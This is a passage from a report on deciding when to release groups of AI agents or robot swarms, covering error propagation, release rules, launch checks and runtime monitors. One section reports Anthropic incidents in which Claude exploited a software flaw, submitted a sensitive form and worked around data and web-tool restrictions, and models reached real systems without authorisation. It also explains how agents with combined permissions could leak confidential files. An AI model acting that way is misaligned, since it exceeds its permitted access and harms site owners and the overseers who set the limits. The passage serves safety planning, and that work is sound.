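In a group, one agent can build on another's mistake. Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent groups, 7.8 in peer-to-peer groups, 5.1 in hybrid groups and 4.4 in centralised ones. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' records, of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not counts of wrong answers. Groups failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The figure of 17.2 is also hard to interpret, because independent agents don't coordinate and, by the study's own count, had no coordination failures.

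Counts of specific mistakes are more informative. Agents in centralised groups left out a fact they had already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% in independent groups, so a coordinator that reads all the results seems to catch omissions. More communication also created new mistakes. Misunderstandings and conflicts over who should do what occurred in 12.4% of cases in hybrid groups, compared with 1.8% in centralised ones.

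*AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system built around such checks. Before work starts, a planning model assigns the roles. Each piece of work then gets a responsible agent, a description of the expected result and conditions for accepting it. A supervising agent reviews each result and sends faulty work back for correction. Work that depends on a result can't begin until the supervisor has accepted that result.

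They tested this on the same Minecraft crafting game in which every group had done badly. Their system got 87 of 117 problems right, compared with 71 for a single agent using the same model. In one example, the single agent burned its only log to make charcoal and then wrongly declared the goal impossible. In the group, a recipe specialist first worked out that the log was needed for planks. Without the supervisors' reviews, the group got only 72 right, so most of its advantage depended on those reviews.

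Li and colleagues also adapted the four arrangements from Kim and colleagues to the same problems. The ranking changed completely:

| Arrangement | Change from single agent, Kim and colleagues (%) | Problems right out of 117, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 71 |
| Independent | −70.0 | 82 |
| Hybrid | −39.1 | 61 |
| Centralised | −50.3 | 57 |
| Peer-to-peer | −41.5 | 46 |

Independent groups went from worst to best. Li and colleagues used a newer model and let the independent agents act on the same inventory, so one could build on another's progress. They report no token counts for the comparison, so the groups may have had more computing power. Each arrangement ran only once, and the full system beat the independent group by just five problems. Still, the result shows that a sequential task does not always rule out using a group, and that the labels "independent" and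 "centralised" are of little use unless the details match.

The same system raised the success rate on 20 long programming tasks by 10 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. Programming suits this method because software tests can determine whether the work is acceptable. A reviewing agent has less evidence when it judges a market forecast.

### When the agents make the same mistake

A second opinion helps only if it can differ from the first. Suppose three agents each give a wrong answer to 20% of questions, and the group follows the majority. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong on

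3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

of questions. Now suppose that on half of the questions the three always succeed or fail together, perhaps because they run on the same model. The group is then wrong on 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10.4% = 15.2% of questions. More agents could reduce the second part of this sum, but the first would keep the total above 10% however many agents the organisation paid for.

To study how mistakes survive review, Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Inverse-Wisdom Law*, planted an error in one agent's answer, asked a second agent to criticise it and had a third decide. They ran 12,804 trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in various positions. On GAIA questions, the error survived in 94.0% of trials with three Gemini agents, 24.3% with three Claude agents and 22.9% with three GPT agents. On software faults, the GPT figure rose to 84.2%. How often reviewing agents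 let an error through therefore depends on the model and the task.

The experiment didn't test the paper's broader "law" that adding agents makes errors more stable in groups dominated by one family of models, because every chain had three agents. Every error was also planted, so the figures don't show how often such groups go wrong in normal work or how often two models independently make the same mistake.

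A second claim, that similarity between agents can double the failure rate, seems to come from a calculation error. The paper defines two rates for the last agent: how often it rejects a correct criticism, and how often it goes along with a reviewer who missed the error. Apart from rounding, the reported figures add up to the total failure rate in every row of results, as they would if they were shares of all trials and already included the reviewer's accuracy. The paper then multiplies them by the reviewer's accuracy again, which makes the expected failure rate too low. If the reviewer is right half the time, the expected rate is exactly half the observed rate, and the paper attributes the difference to similarity.

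Shehata and Li also conclude that the deciding agent must come from a different model family than the agent that made the error, but their own results are mixed. When a Claude agent decided after two Gemini agents, the error survived in 86.7% of GAIA trials. The lowest survival rate in the experiment, 4.9%, came from three Claude agents working on multi-turn conversations. Choosing a different model can help, but only testing can show whether a particular combination does. It can also reduce accuracy. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralised groups, those groups scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups made up entirely of the stronger model.

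### Four questions before release

These experiments suggest a short test for anyone deciding whether to release a group of agents on a task.

1. Can the task be divided? List the parts and mark each one that needs another part's result. If nearly all of them form a single chain, start with one agent.
2. Can someone check the results before they take effect? The check should be cheaper than the work and should rest on something outside the group, such as a software test, a source document or a person.
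3. Are the agents' errors independent? Give the agents questions with known answers and count how often two of them fail on the same one. If each fails on 20% and the errors are independent, they should both fail on about 4%.
4. Is the extra cost justified? Compare the group with the best single agent that the same money could buy.

Suppose a company wants the renewal dates from 2,000 contracts. The job divides easily, and a clerk can check a sample against the originals. But agents that share a model may all misread the same standard clause, so the sample should include every common type of contract. Moving a live customer database to new software suits a group of agents much less, because each step changes what the next one has to work with, and a mistake may affect customers before anyone reviews it.

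Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a measure for the fourth question, which they call collaboration gain:

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

Here Φ_M is the group's performance and Φ_S is the best a single agent can achieve with the same resources. If Γ is above 1, working together improves performance more than giving one agent the extra computing would. In the study by Kim and colleagues, centralised groups had a Γ of about 1.8 in finance and 0.5 in crafting.

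A Γ below 1 doesn't always rule out a group. Agents working in parallel may finish sooner, and a single agent eventually stops benefiting from a larger budget. In Tran and Kiela's tests, a single agent's average score rose only from 42.1% to 42.6% when the budget increased from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. An organisation that can spend more tokens at that point could reasonably try a group, provided it measures the result at the budget it intends to use.

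Costs can grow quickly with size. A single agent in the study by Kim and colleagues took 7.2 turns of reasoning per task on average, a centralised group 27.7 and a hybrid group 44.3. They fitted a curve for the number of turns T with n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The curve gives about 157 turns for ten agents, nearly 22 times as many as for one, but this figure is an extrapolation from smaller groups. In a separate test with up to nine agents, groups using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with more.

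### Access as a release condition

A group may suit its task well and still do harm through the access it has. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which the company's model Claude acted on real websites in ways that nobody intended. Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

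In July, Anthropic had disclosed more serious incidents, in which some of its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Isolation from the internet was in effect a release condition, and trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment could have shown that this condition was not met.

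A single agent can take any of these actions, but a group makes access harder to judge because permissions combine. Suppose one agent can read confidential files but can't reach the internet, while another can post to websites but can't open the files. Each looks safe alone, but if they can exchange messages, the group can publish the files. The person who approves the release therefore has to consider what the agents can do together.

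How the organisation enforces a limit also matters. An instruction to stay off certain websites works only if every agent follows it, and a restriction in one tool fails if an agent can find another route. Blocking the connection outside the agents' control is more reliable. Actions that are hard to undo, such as submitting a form or paying a bill, need the same kind of control, because a reviewer who sees the result afterwards is too late to prevent them. The group should either lack permission to take these actions or have to wait for a person's approval.

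Tight limits don't suit tasks that need the live web. An evaluation on stored copies of websites can't fully show how agents will behave on sites that change or respond to them. An organisation that tests a group offline and then releases it online changes one of the conditions under which the test results held.

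## Turning test results into a written release rule

A release rule turns results from places where a swarm has been tested into instructions for new places, in terms an operator can check on the spot.

Aviation regulators already require something similar for drones. *OSO 23*, a safety objective of the UK Civil Aviation Authority, requires the environmental conditions for safe flight to be "defined, measurable and adhered to". They must appear in the flight manual or an equivalent document and include any limits the designer has provided. Its companion, *OSO 24*, requires the aircraft to perform as intended in those conditions and the applicant to supply evidence that it does. *OSO 24* doesn't apply to the two lowest of six risk levels, where an operator can state limits without proving that the aircraft performs as intended within them. The levels come from the Specific Operations Risk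 Assessment, which EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) describes as a way to make the required evidence proportionate to the risk.

In effect, the stated conditions are an operational design domain for one type of aircraft. A swarm also needs limits on its group behaviour. Six steps lead from test results to a complete rule:

1. List the assumptions that the design depends on.
2. Give each assumption something to measure and a limit.
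3. Tighten each limit to allow for measurement error.
4. Set outer limits on area, duration, number of agents and permitted actions.
5. State what ends the run.
6. Name who may approve an exception.

### Finding the assumptions

Designers forget some of their own assumptions, so it helps to start from questions. In *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, Hunt and Hauert (2020) propose ten questions that engineers should answer satisfactorily before a swarm leaves the laboratory. Their example is a hypothetical swarm of 100 "bubblebots", small floating robots that spread over an enclosed harbour, measure pollution and light up to show their readings.

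Four questions concern the deployment as a whole: whether it is ethical, whether it is legal, whether anyone can analyse a failure afterwards, and whether users can intervene to prevent unwanted behaviour. The other six cover three kinds of harm, each considered for a single robot and for the swarm.

| Kind of harm | From one bubblebot | From the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | A seabird eats it, or it sinks and becomes litter | The robots crowd together and damage boats, or disturb feeding animals |
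| Behavioural | An unreliable light worries people on the harbourside | Pollution goes unnoticed, or a false alarm disrupts the harbour |
| Security | Someone reprograms it or takes over its radio | Someone adds robots with false readings, or plants a fake pollutant |

Reviewing the swarm separately exposes assumptions that a review of one robot would miss. A single bubblebot may be too small to damage a boat, but the design assumes that a hundred of them will stay spread out. The answers can also conflict. To stop the swarm, an operator broadcasts a message that sends every robot to one area for collection, which could cause the crowding that damages boats. The release rule should therefore specify a collection point away from the moorings.

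Hunt and Hauert call their exercise theoretical, and many of their answers are plans for future trials and safeguards. The checklist also specifies no limits, so an engineer could answer all ten questions without giving the operator anything to measure.

### Limits that someone can measure

AERoS, the assurance process that Abeywickrama and colleagues propose, goes further towards numbers. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, specifying the test data, designing the group behaviour, verifying it and deploying the swarm. The second stage produced the floor and crowding limits for the cloakroom robots, along with others such as these:

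- Fewer than 10% of the robots are stationary outside the delivery site at any time. A robot counts as stationary after ten seconds without moving.
- The swarm has no collision faster than 0.5 metres per second during a day without faults.
- Robots stay below 0.25 metres per second within three metres of a guest.
- A trained person monitors between 5 and 20 robots.
- If half the robots lose the motors on half their wheels, the number of stationary robots rises by less than 10%.

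The limit on stationary robots specifies which robots count, where and after how long, but its effect still depends on the size of the swarm. With 100 robots, nine may stand still. With five, a single stopped robot is 20% of the swarm, so the limit allows none. The operator can check the slope of the floor before a run, but not this limit, because it concerns what the robots do once they are moving. It therefore belongs with the conditions that end a run.

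Testing against a clear requirement may show that a swarm isn't ready. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested the limit on stationary robots and a second requirement, that no robot ever enters a marked zone in front of the fire exit. Five robots had to find and deliver three carriers in a room 3.7 metres square. The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulation, ten in a detailed one and five with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also used model checking, in which a program explores every state a mathematical model can reach.

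The swarm broke the fire-exit requirement at every level of testing. In the real trials, a robot was in the forbidden zone for 73 of the 200 seconds on average, compared with 46 in the detailed simulation. The swarm also broke the limit on stationary robots in the simple simulation, and the team did not test that limit on real robots. The robots moved at random as they searched, and the tape around the exit did not affect them. The team suggests placing a radio beacon at the exit and redesigning the robots to avoid it. Until tests show that this works, an operator who follows the requirement shouldn't release the swarm in that room.

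Each limit then needs a margin, because the operator's measurement may be wrong. The cloakroom robots' limit for floor slope is 20 degrees, so if the instrument can be wrong by two degrees, the operator should refuse any reading above 18. The limit on crowding is four objects per square metre, and if a quick count can miss one object in ten, the written limit falls to 3.6. Conditions may also worsen after the count. If arriving guests could add another object per square metre before the run ends, the limit at the start falls to about 2.6.

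These margins don't cover the reality gap, which only tests on real robots near the limit can measure. Tightening them also makes the operator refuse some releases that would have worked.

### Outer limits

Outer limits apply even when every measured condition looks good. The proposed US rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight, known as Part 108, would set several such limits. According to Woolpert's *Part 108*, an aerial survey operator could have at most 25 active aircraft. If the operator held a permit instead of a full certificate, each aircraft could weigh no more than 110 pounds (50 kilograms) and fly only over areas below a certain population density. The Federal Aviation Administration sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July 2026, but its text was not yet public when Harrison (2026) reported this in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*.

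A deploying organisation can set tighter limits for a particular mission. In *Industry Led Use-Case Development for Human-Swarm Operations*, Clark, Naiseh and colleagues asked 11 professionals who design or operate unmanned vehicles to plan swarm missions. In the combined scenario, drones search for survivors after a hurricane. Before launch, the operator assigns them to blocks of airspace and sets time limits.

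For software agents, the most important outer limits concern actions. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines an "operational envelope" that includes the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the safety properties that must always hold and the regulations that apply. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a maximum run length before a checkpoint and proposes narrowing the agent's permitted tools when its surroundings become less favourable. It is a position paper without experiments and covers only single agents, so it does not address the combined permissions of a group.

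Vague wording can undo any of these limits. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns that a label such as "indoor operation" leaves out facts that affect the risk. These include the tools, the loads, the kinds of object and how close people will be. Before each task, its proposed admission check would confirm that:

- the task matches the robot's tested abilities;
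- the robot's configuration and health are as expected;
- the surroundings are suitable;
- the necessary permissions and supervision are in place;
- monitoring, protection and fallback are available;
- the supporting evidence is still valid.

The result is to allow, restrict, deny or escalate the task. The survey reports no test of this check.

Evidence can go out of date quickly, particularly for software. In an example from *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), an AI agent must collect signed statements from a testing system, a code review and a security scan before it can deploy new code. Each statement has an expiry time and applies only to that request, so the agent can't vouch for its own work or reuse a test result from an earlier request.

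### Ending the run and approving exceptions

An instruction to "stop if something goes wrong" leaves people to decide during operation what counts as wrong and how to respond. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying, for each monitored condition, a signal and how often to read it, a threshold, a response with a deadline, and a person with authority to resolve the problem. For the cloakroom, the rule might be to check the robots' positions every second and halt the swarm within five seconds if 10% or more are stationary outside the delivery site. Only the floor supervisor could then restart it.

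Different faults need different responses. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) describes a swarm designed to continue with reduced abilities after a fault. Each drone carries a safety monitor that runs on separate hardware and can override the swarm software. If satellite positioning becomes too imprecise, the drone lands. If it loses contact with the swarm, it returns to base. If a motor falters or the battery voltage drops too low, the monitor limits the drone's speed, and healthy drones take over any work that requires agility.

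The professionals in Clark and colleagues' workshop chose instead to have drones that lose communication follow their last instruction, then patrol until the link returns. This may keep a search going, but without a time limit the drones could patrol until their batteries run out. Returning to base is also risky because many drones may arrive together, so Giacomossi and colleagues assign each drone its own altitude for the return.

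Their design exists only on paper. They analysed it with a mathematical model and a walkthrough of one motor failure, and left hardware and flight tests for later. The target is fewer than one uncontrolled crash per ten million flight hours. If C is the share of dangerous faults that the monitor catches, the model requires

10⁻⁴ × (1 − C) + 10⁻⁸ < 10⁻⁷

so C must exceed 0.9991. The equation has terms for the flight computer and the monitor's own hardware, but none for the motors. The thresholds for battery voltage, positioning error and radio silence are symbols without values, so a team would still have to measure them for its own drones.

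Sometimes conditions will fall just outside the rule. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an admission check for robots with four outcomes: accept, reject, defer and escalate. Deferral is easy to overlook, but waiting an hour for the wind to drop may make an exception unnecessary. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for business software, an action that needs approval halts before it has any effect. Developers test in advance that the program obeys both approvals and refusals, and an agent that is refused may not try again through another agent.

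For each condition that can be waived, the rule should name one role, with a deputy, that has the authority to waive it, so that an operator refused by one manager can't ask another. A mission commander can accept a higher risk of losing robots, but can't give the landowner's permission or decide that the robots can climb a steeper slope than the designer tested. If nobody with the right authority is available, the operator doesn't release the swarm.

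### A screen for the ten environments

The site-finding colony's results show what a release rule can achieve. Suppose the organisation expects places like the ten simulated environments that Crandall and colleagues tested, all equally likely. It could release the swarm everywhere, exclude the two hard environments (6 and 10), or use an imperfect screen that allows release in 90% of easy environments and 20% of hard ones.

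| Policy | Average share of robots at the best site (%) | Lowest share in any admitted environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Release everywhere | 62.2 | 3.3 |
| Exclude environments 6 and 10 | 76.3 | 58.0 |
| Use the imperfect screen | 72.6 | 3.3 |

For every ten places, the imperfect screen would admit 7.2 easy ones and 0.4 hard ones on average. The easy environments average 76.3% and the hard ones 6.05%, so the average over all releases is

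(7.2 × 76.3 + 0.4 × 6.05) / 7.6 = 72.6%

The screen achieves most of the possible improvement in the average, but the worst case returns to 3.3% because the screen still passes environment 10 one time in five. About one release in 19 would be in a hard environment.

The 90% and 20% are invented, but any screen will make some errors. The operator can't check directly whether the best site lies beyond an adequate one, as it did in environments 6 and 10, because nobody knows where the best site is until the swarm finds it. The screen has to rely on clues, such as a map showing a likely site close to the hub and broken ground beyond it.

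A screen also has to measure the right kind of failure. A rule against releasing the swarm wherever traps caught more than a quarter of the robots would allow release in environment 6, where under 9% of the robots reached the best site, and prohibit it in environment 8, where 71% did.

The improvement from 62.2% to 76.3% is also partly due to hindsight. Removing the two lowest of any ten scores raises the average, and here the environments to exclude were chosen after the results were known. To test whether a screen works, the team should write it down, create new landscapes, and have people apply it using only the information an operator would have. The team should then run the swarm in every landscape, including those that fail the screen, to learn how many of the rejected landscapes were suitable.

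### How likely the conditions must be

Passing a screen makes good conditions more likely without guaranteeing them, so the organisation has to decide how likely is likely enough. Let p be the chance that the conditions are right, given everything the operator has checked. Let G be the gain if they are right and L the loss if they are wrong. V is the value of the best alternative, such as waiting or sending people instead. On average, releasing the swarm is worth pG − (1 − p)L. This is better than the alternative if

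p > (V + L) / (G + L)

With G = 100, L = 300 and V = 20, p must exceed 320/400, or 0.8.

Suppose these values apply to the ten environments and the eight easy ones count as right. Without a screen, p is exactly 0.8, so releasing everywhere is worth 20 on average, the same as never releasing. Among places that pass the imperfect screen, p rises to 7.2/7.6, or about 0.95. Over all occasions, including the 24% that the screen refuses, the average value becomes

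0.72 × 100 − 0.04 × 300 + 0.24 × 20 = 64.8

A screen that makes mistakes in both directions would therefore more than triple the value of the swarm to the organisation.

The screen's benefit depends on where the swarm goes. If half the places in a new region are hard, p is only about 0.82 with the same screen. If 60% are hard, p is 0.75, and the operator shouldn't release the swarm even in a place that passes. The rule should therefore name the region for which someone has estimated the share of hard places.

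The threshold also depends on what happens if the swarm isn't released. If waiting would leave an injured person without help, V could be −100, and the threshold would fall to 0.5. The deploying organisation should settle such values in advance, because an operator at the launch site doesn't have time to weigh an injury against a delay and usually lacks the authority to do so. Some harms should be left out of this calculation. For example, aviation's limit on crashes per flight hour doesn't rise when a mission is more valuable.

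Because p applies to all the conditions together, a long rule is harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose a rule has 20 conditions and each one, once checked, holds with 99% probability. The 1% chances of error could add up to 20%, so the probability that all 20 conditions hold may be as low as 80%. Bensalem and colleagues use the same kind of bound to combine three layers of safety checks.

### What thirty clean trials prove

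Estimates of p come from tests, and a small number of tests without a failure can't rule out a substantial failure rate. If a swarm fails in a share q of runs, its chance of completing 30 independent trials without a failure is (1 − q)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives q = 9.5%, so after 30 clean trials the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is still nearly 10%. When no trial fails, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

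| Result | Highest failure rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 trials, 1 failure | about 15% |
| 30 trials, no failures | about 10% |
| 299 trials, no failures | 1% |
| 2,995 trials, no failures | 0.1% |

The trials also have to resemble the releases. Thirty runs in one landscape provide a lot of evidence about that landscape but little about the next, so the sample size for testing a screen is the number of landscapes. If a swarm did well in eight new landscapes that passed the screen, up to 31% of passing landscapes could still be hard. To be 95% confident that p is above 0.8, the team would need to test at least 14 new landscapes that pass the screen and get no bad results.

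Such tests cannot show very low failure rates. Showing fewer than one crash per ten million flight hours would take about 30 million hours without a crash. Giacomossi and colleagues instead calculate the rate from the reliability of the parts. This is sensible, but the uncertainty then lies in the figures for the parts, which in their case are assumptions and design targets.

### Conditions that nobody listed

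These calculations cover only the conditions that someone thought to list. Bensalem and colleagues argue that the possible failures of an AI agent are open-ended, so nobody can list them all at the design stage. The same is true of a robot swarm exposed to people, animals and weather. An operator who has ticked every item on the list may therefore believe that p is 0.95 when it is much lower.

Outer limits help because they cap the harm even when nobody predicted its cause. A three-kilogram cloakroom robot moving at 0.25 metres per second has about 0.09 joules of kinetic energy, whatever made it run into a guest. At two metres per second, the top speed of the robots in the fire-exit tests, it has six joules, 64 times as much. Limits such as a speed cap reduce L, and therefore the required p. In the earlier example, reducing L from 300 to 100 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6. Even if the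 tighter limits also cut the gain from 100 to 80, the threshold is only 0.67.

This works only if the speed limit still holds during the failure. If the robots' ordinary software enforces the limit, a fault in that software can remove it. A motor that can't exceed the limit is safer, and so is a separate monitor. Giacomossi and colleagues propose such a monitor, but it is too heavy for drones under about ten kilograms.

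The cap must also fit the harm. Running the robots at a quarter of the speed would not have kept them from blocking the fire exit. Limiting the run to five minutes doesn't protect a confidential file, because a software agent can publish it in a second. Only withholding the permission would help, and some tasks require it. If the worst outcome within the outer limits is still intolerable, the decision depends entirely on the list, and in an open environment that is a good reason to refuse release.

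## Checking and recording conditions at launch and afterwards

A release rule helps only if the operator checks on the day that the place, the time and the swarm satisfy it. In this launch check, the operator measures each condition, confirms that every agent has the same instructions, and tests the means of recall.

### At the launch site

Operators should measure each condition where the swarm will work, which is often some distance from where they are standing. Wind usually strengthens with height, so a reading at head height can be within the limit when the wind 60 metres up exceeds it. Averages can also hide local crowding. A cloakroom of 100 square metres containing a total of 200 boxes and robots averages two objects per square metre, which is within the coat-fetching robots' limit of four, even if the square metre next to the door holds six.

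The rule should also set a maximum age for each measurement, and the operator should check the fastest-changing conditions last. Somebody then has to notice the result, which doesn't always happen. The crew of a drone show in Melbourne, for example, missed a display of the wind speed.

Next, every agent needs the same instructions, in the version that the designer tested. The operator can easily compare them by having each agent report a checksum, a short code calculated from a file that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. Suppose three of the site-finding colony's 100 robots still have last week's program, with a lower quorum threshold. They could start signalling for a mediocre site near the hub before the others have seen anything better. A spot check of ten robots would miss all three about 73% of the time, so the check should cover the whole swarm. For software agents,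 it should also cover the model version, the tools and the permissions. Matching checksums show only that the files are identical, so the operator still has to compare them with the approved version.

The recall test should resemble a real recall. In the harbour swarm imagined by Hunt and Hauert, the robots pass the operator's stop message from one to the next. A test beside the quay would probably succeed because the robots are still close together, but once they have spread out, a gap wider than their radio range could cut off every robot beyond it. The operator should therefore send a few robots to the far edge first, call them back, and record how many return and how long they take.

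A roll call can have the same weakness. In the simulation in *Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness* (Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues, 2016), the operator can have one robot count its group. That robot signals its neighbours to stop, they pass the request on, and the operator receives the number of connected robots. The count leaves out robots that the relay can't reach, so the operator has to compare it with the number released.

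### Waiting for a swarm to settle

A badly timed command can still harm the performance of a swarm that passes every check. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defines neglect benevolence, the idea that an operator may get a better result by leaving a swarm alone for a while. Sycara (2016), one of the team, states the definition in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* using the rules by which the swarm moves, a measure of performance such as the time to reach a goal, one human input, and a set of desired goal states. A state of the swarm is neglect benevolent if applying the input in that state makes performance worse than waiting would. The system exhibits neglect benevolence if at least one such state exists.

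A single robot on a straight track is enough to show the effect. In this invented example, x is the robot's position in metres, g is its goal, and its speed is a tenth of the remaining distance per second:

dx/dt = 0.1 × (g − x)

The robot starts at 0 and is heading for a goal at 10 metres when the operator decides that it should stop at 4 metres instead. If the operator changes the goal at once, the robot slows down as it approaches the 4-metre mark and takes about 37 seconds to get within ten centimetres of it. If the operator waits 5.1 seconds, the robot is already at the mark, because the more distant goal made it drive faster. If the operator waits 20 seconds, the robot has overshot, and the whole manoeuvre takes about 58 seconds.

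Nagavalli and colleagues proved that a class of linear systems has this property, and Sycara describes the result as covering every stable linear time-invariant system. In such a system, the rules of motion are linear, stay the same over time and bring the system to rest by themselves. The team also produced an algorithm for finding the best time to give a command. In a simulated change of formation, a command after 10.0 seconds was too early, and the best time was 20.6 seconds. Some deadlines could be met only by delaying the command. Sycara also shows a swarm that split when its operator redirected it immediately, so that only four robots reached the new goal, whereas all of them reached it when the operator waited.

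Calculating the best moment for a command means working out how long the swarm would take to settle if the command came at each possible time. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, suggests using simpler clues: the time since the last command, how accurately the robots are following the intended direction, and how well they are staying together. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that participants in a formation task learned to approximate the best moment, and that a display of the values the robots were converging on could help them.

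The proof applies to a command that redirects a swarm already in motion. Robots on the ground before release are not settling into anything, so the proof gives no reason to expect a later launch to go better, though there may be other reasons to wait, such as wind. The proof is more relevant to a launch in stages. If drones are meant to take off, hover and form a network before they receive the order to begin, that order is a later input, and giving it too early may do harm. Even then, the proof may not apply, because it assumes a linear system, and real swarms with obstacles, collisions and failing radios are seldom linear.

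Kapellmann-Zafra and colleagues provide some evidence about the minutes just after release. Their 25 simulated robots had ten minutes to gather in a room divided by two walls into three connected areas. The operator could see only one robot's sensor readings at a time. Without human help, the largest cluster at the end contained 42% of the robots. Untrained operators reached 51% to 59% in their last trial, but across all the trials without a view of the whole room, they did no better than a program that issued random commands. With that view, untrained operators reached 90%.

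Three experts from the development team averaged about 85% without that view. They waited an average of 43 seconds before their first command, compared with 3 to 12 seconds for the untrained groups. During the wait, the robots formed small local clusters, which were easier to lead through the gaps than scattered robots. The experts also had hours of practice and asked for more sensor readings, so the experiment can't show how much the waiting helped. It suggests that operators should know how long the swarm needs to settle before they first try to steer it. This advice doesn't apply to an emergency stop, where a delay could do much more harm.

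### Correcting the swarm after release

An organisation that launches after only a quick check may be relying on the operator to correct any problems. Ashcraft and colleagues tested how well operators can help the site-finding colony by placing virtual beacons on a map. An exploring robot that came near a weak beacon had an 80% chance of being attracted to it. A strong beacon also called robots out of the hub, and those robots ignored any site outside the beacon's range.

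In one simulation, traps surrounded the best site, and an operator who didn't know about them kept placing beacons there. The colony lost at most 21% of its robots when the beacons were weak but at least 80% when they were strong, which could leave too few to reach a decision. In another simulation, the operator had false information about the sites and ignored the robots' reports. With strong beacons, the operator could make the colony choose any site, however bad, while weak beacons led it to choose the best site more often. These operators were programs that never revised their choices, so the results show how much damage strong influence can do, but not how often people would cause it.

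The team then wrote a filter to limit the damage. When a strong beacon drew robots in one direction, the filter let only one to five leave the hub that way, depending on the distance, and held back the rest until robots returned. The filter raised the success rate of a simulated operator that always trusted its original information from 34% to 52%. For another simulated operator, which took account of the robots' reports, the rate rose from 42% to 63%.

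Next, 36 people, most of them students, tried it. Each took part in three simulated missions of about 16 minutes with 100 robots. Everyone used strong beacons. One group could have eight active at a time, another only one, and the third only one with the filter switched on. In one mission the information was correct, in another the map left out some sites, always including the best, and in a third most or all of the quality scores were wrong. The table shows how many missions ended with the colony at the best site.

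| Operator's influence | Correct information | Best site missing | Wrong scores | All missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight beacons | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 25 of 36 (69%) |
| One beacon | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 22 of 36 (61%) |
| One beacon with filter | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 18 of 36 (50%) |

Without an operator, the colony chose the best site in 34% of 300 simulations in the same environments. Operators therefore seem to have helped, though the filter group's advantage is small and could be due to chance. The designers had also made these environments hard for the swarm and included patterns that a person could recognise, which favoured the operators.

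With only 12 missions in each cell, the details are much less certain. A result of 6 out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 21% to 79%. In the statistical analysis, the effect of influence depended on the quality of the information, but none of the differences between individual cells would remain significant after a standard correction for 36 comparisons. These results are too uncertain to conclude, for example, that operators with eight beacons do better when their information is wrong.

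Seven of the 36 missions with eight beacons ran out of time before the colony decided, compared with one in the group with a single beacon. Ashcraft and colleagues observed that constant beacons could stop the colony from reaching agreement. The filter group had six such failures, partly because its operators had too little influence to break a tie between two similar sites. A safeguard that works against a stubborn program can therefore also obstruct a sensible person, so designers need to test it with people before relying on it.

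Even the best group failed in nearly a third of its missions, although its operators had a working link, a clear display and no other tasks. Correcting problems after launch is therefore a poor substitute for finding the traps beforehand.

Many real operators do have other tasks. In *Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*, Popović, Schlafly and colleagues had 16 people collect treasure in a virtual city while adversaries chased them. Three simulated drones could warn them of people nearby. The participants played without drones, with drones whose paths they drew one by one, with drones that searched areas they had shaded on a tablet, with fully autonomous drones, and with drones that combined the shaded areas with the drones' own priorities.

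The eight novices, who had played fewer than 1,000 hours of video games, scored best with fully autonomous drones. They did significantly better than when they drew each path (p = 0.042), but the overall effect of the control method on novices was not significant (p = 0.124). The eight experienced players did slightly better with combined control, but this result was also inconclusive. Nearly all participants said they preferred to shade areas, and only one preferred to give no commands. An operator's wish for more control is therefore weak evidence that more control will improve the result, at least for a busy beginner.

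### Monitors and alerts

Conditions can change after launch, even if the launch check was correct. A runtime monitor is software that checks during operation whether the release conditions still hold, and warns or intervenes if they don't.

Setting the limit that triggers a warning involves a trade-off between missed problems and false alarms. Suppose a monitor reads the wind once a second and each reading has a 0.1% chance of being falsely high. A 20-minute flight has 1,200 readings, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 70%. Waiting for three high readings in a row delays a real warning by two seconds but almost eliminates false alarms if the errors are independent. A jammed sensor violates that assumption because it repeats the same error, so the monitor should also raise an alarm when readings stop changing or stop arriving.

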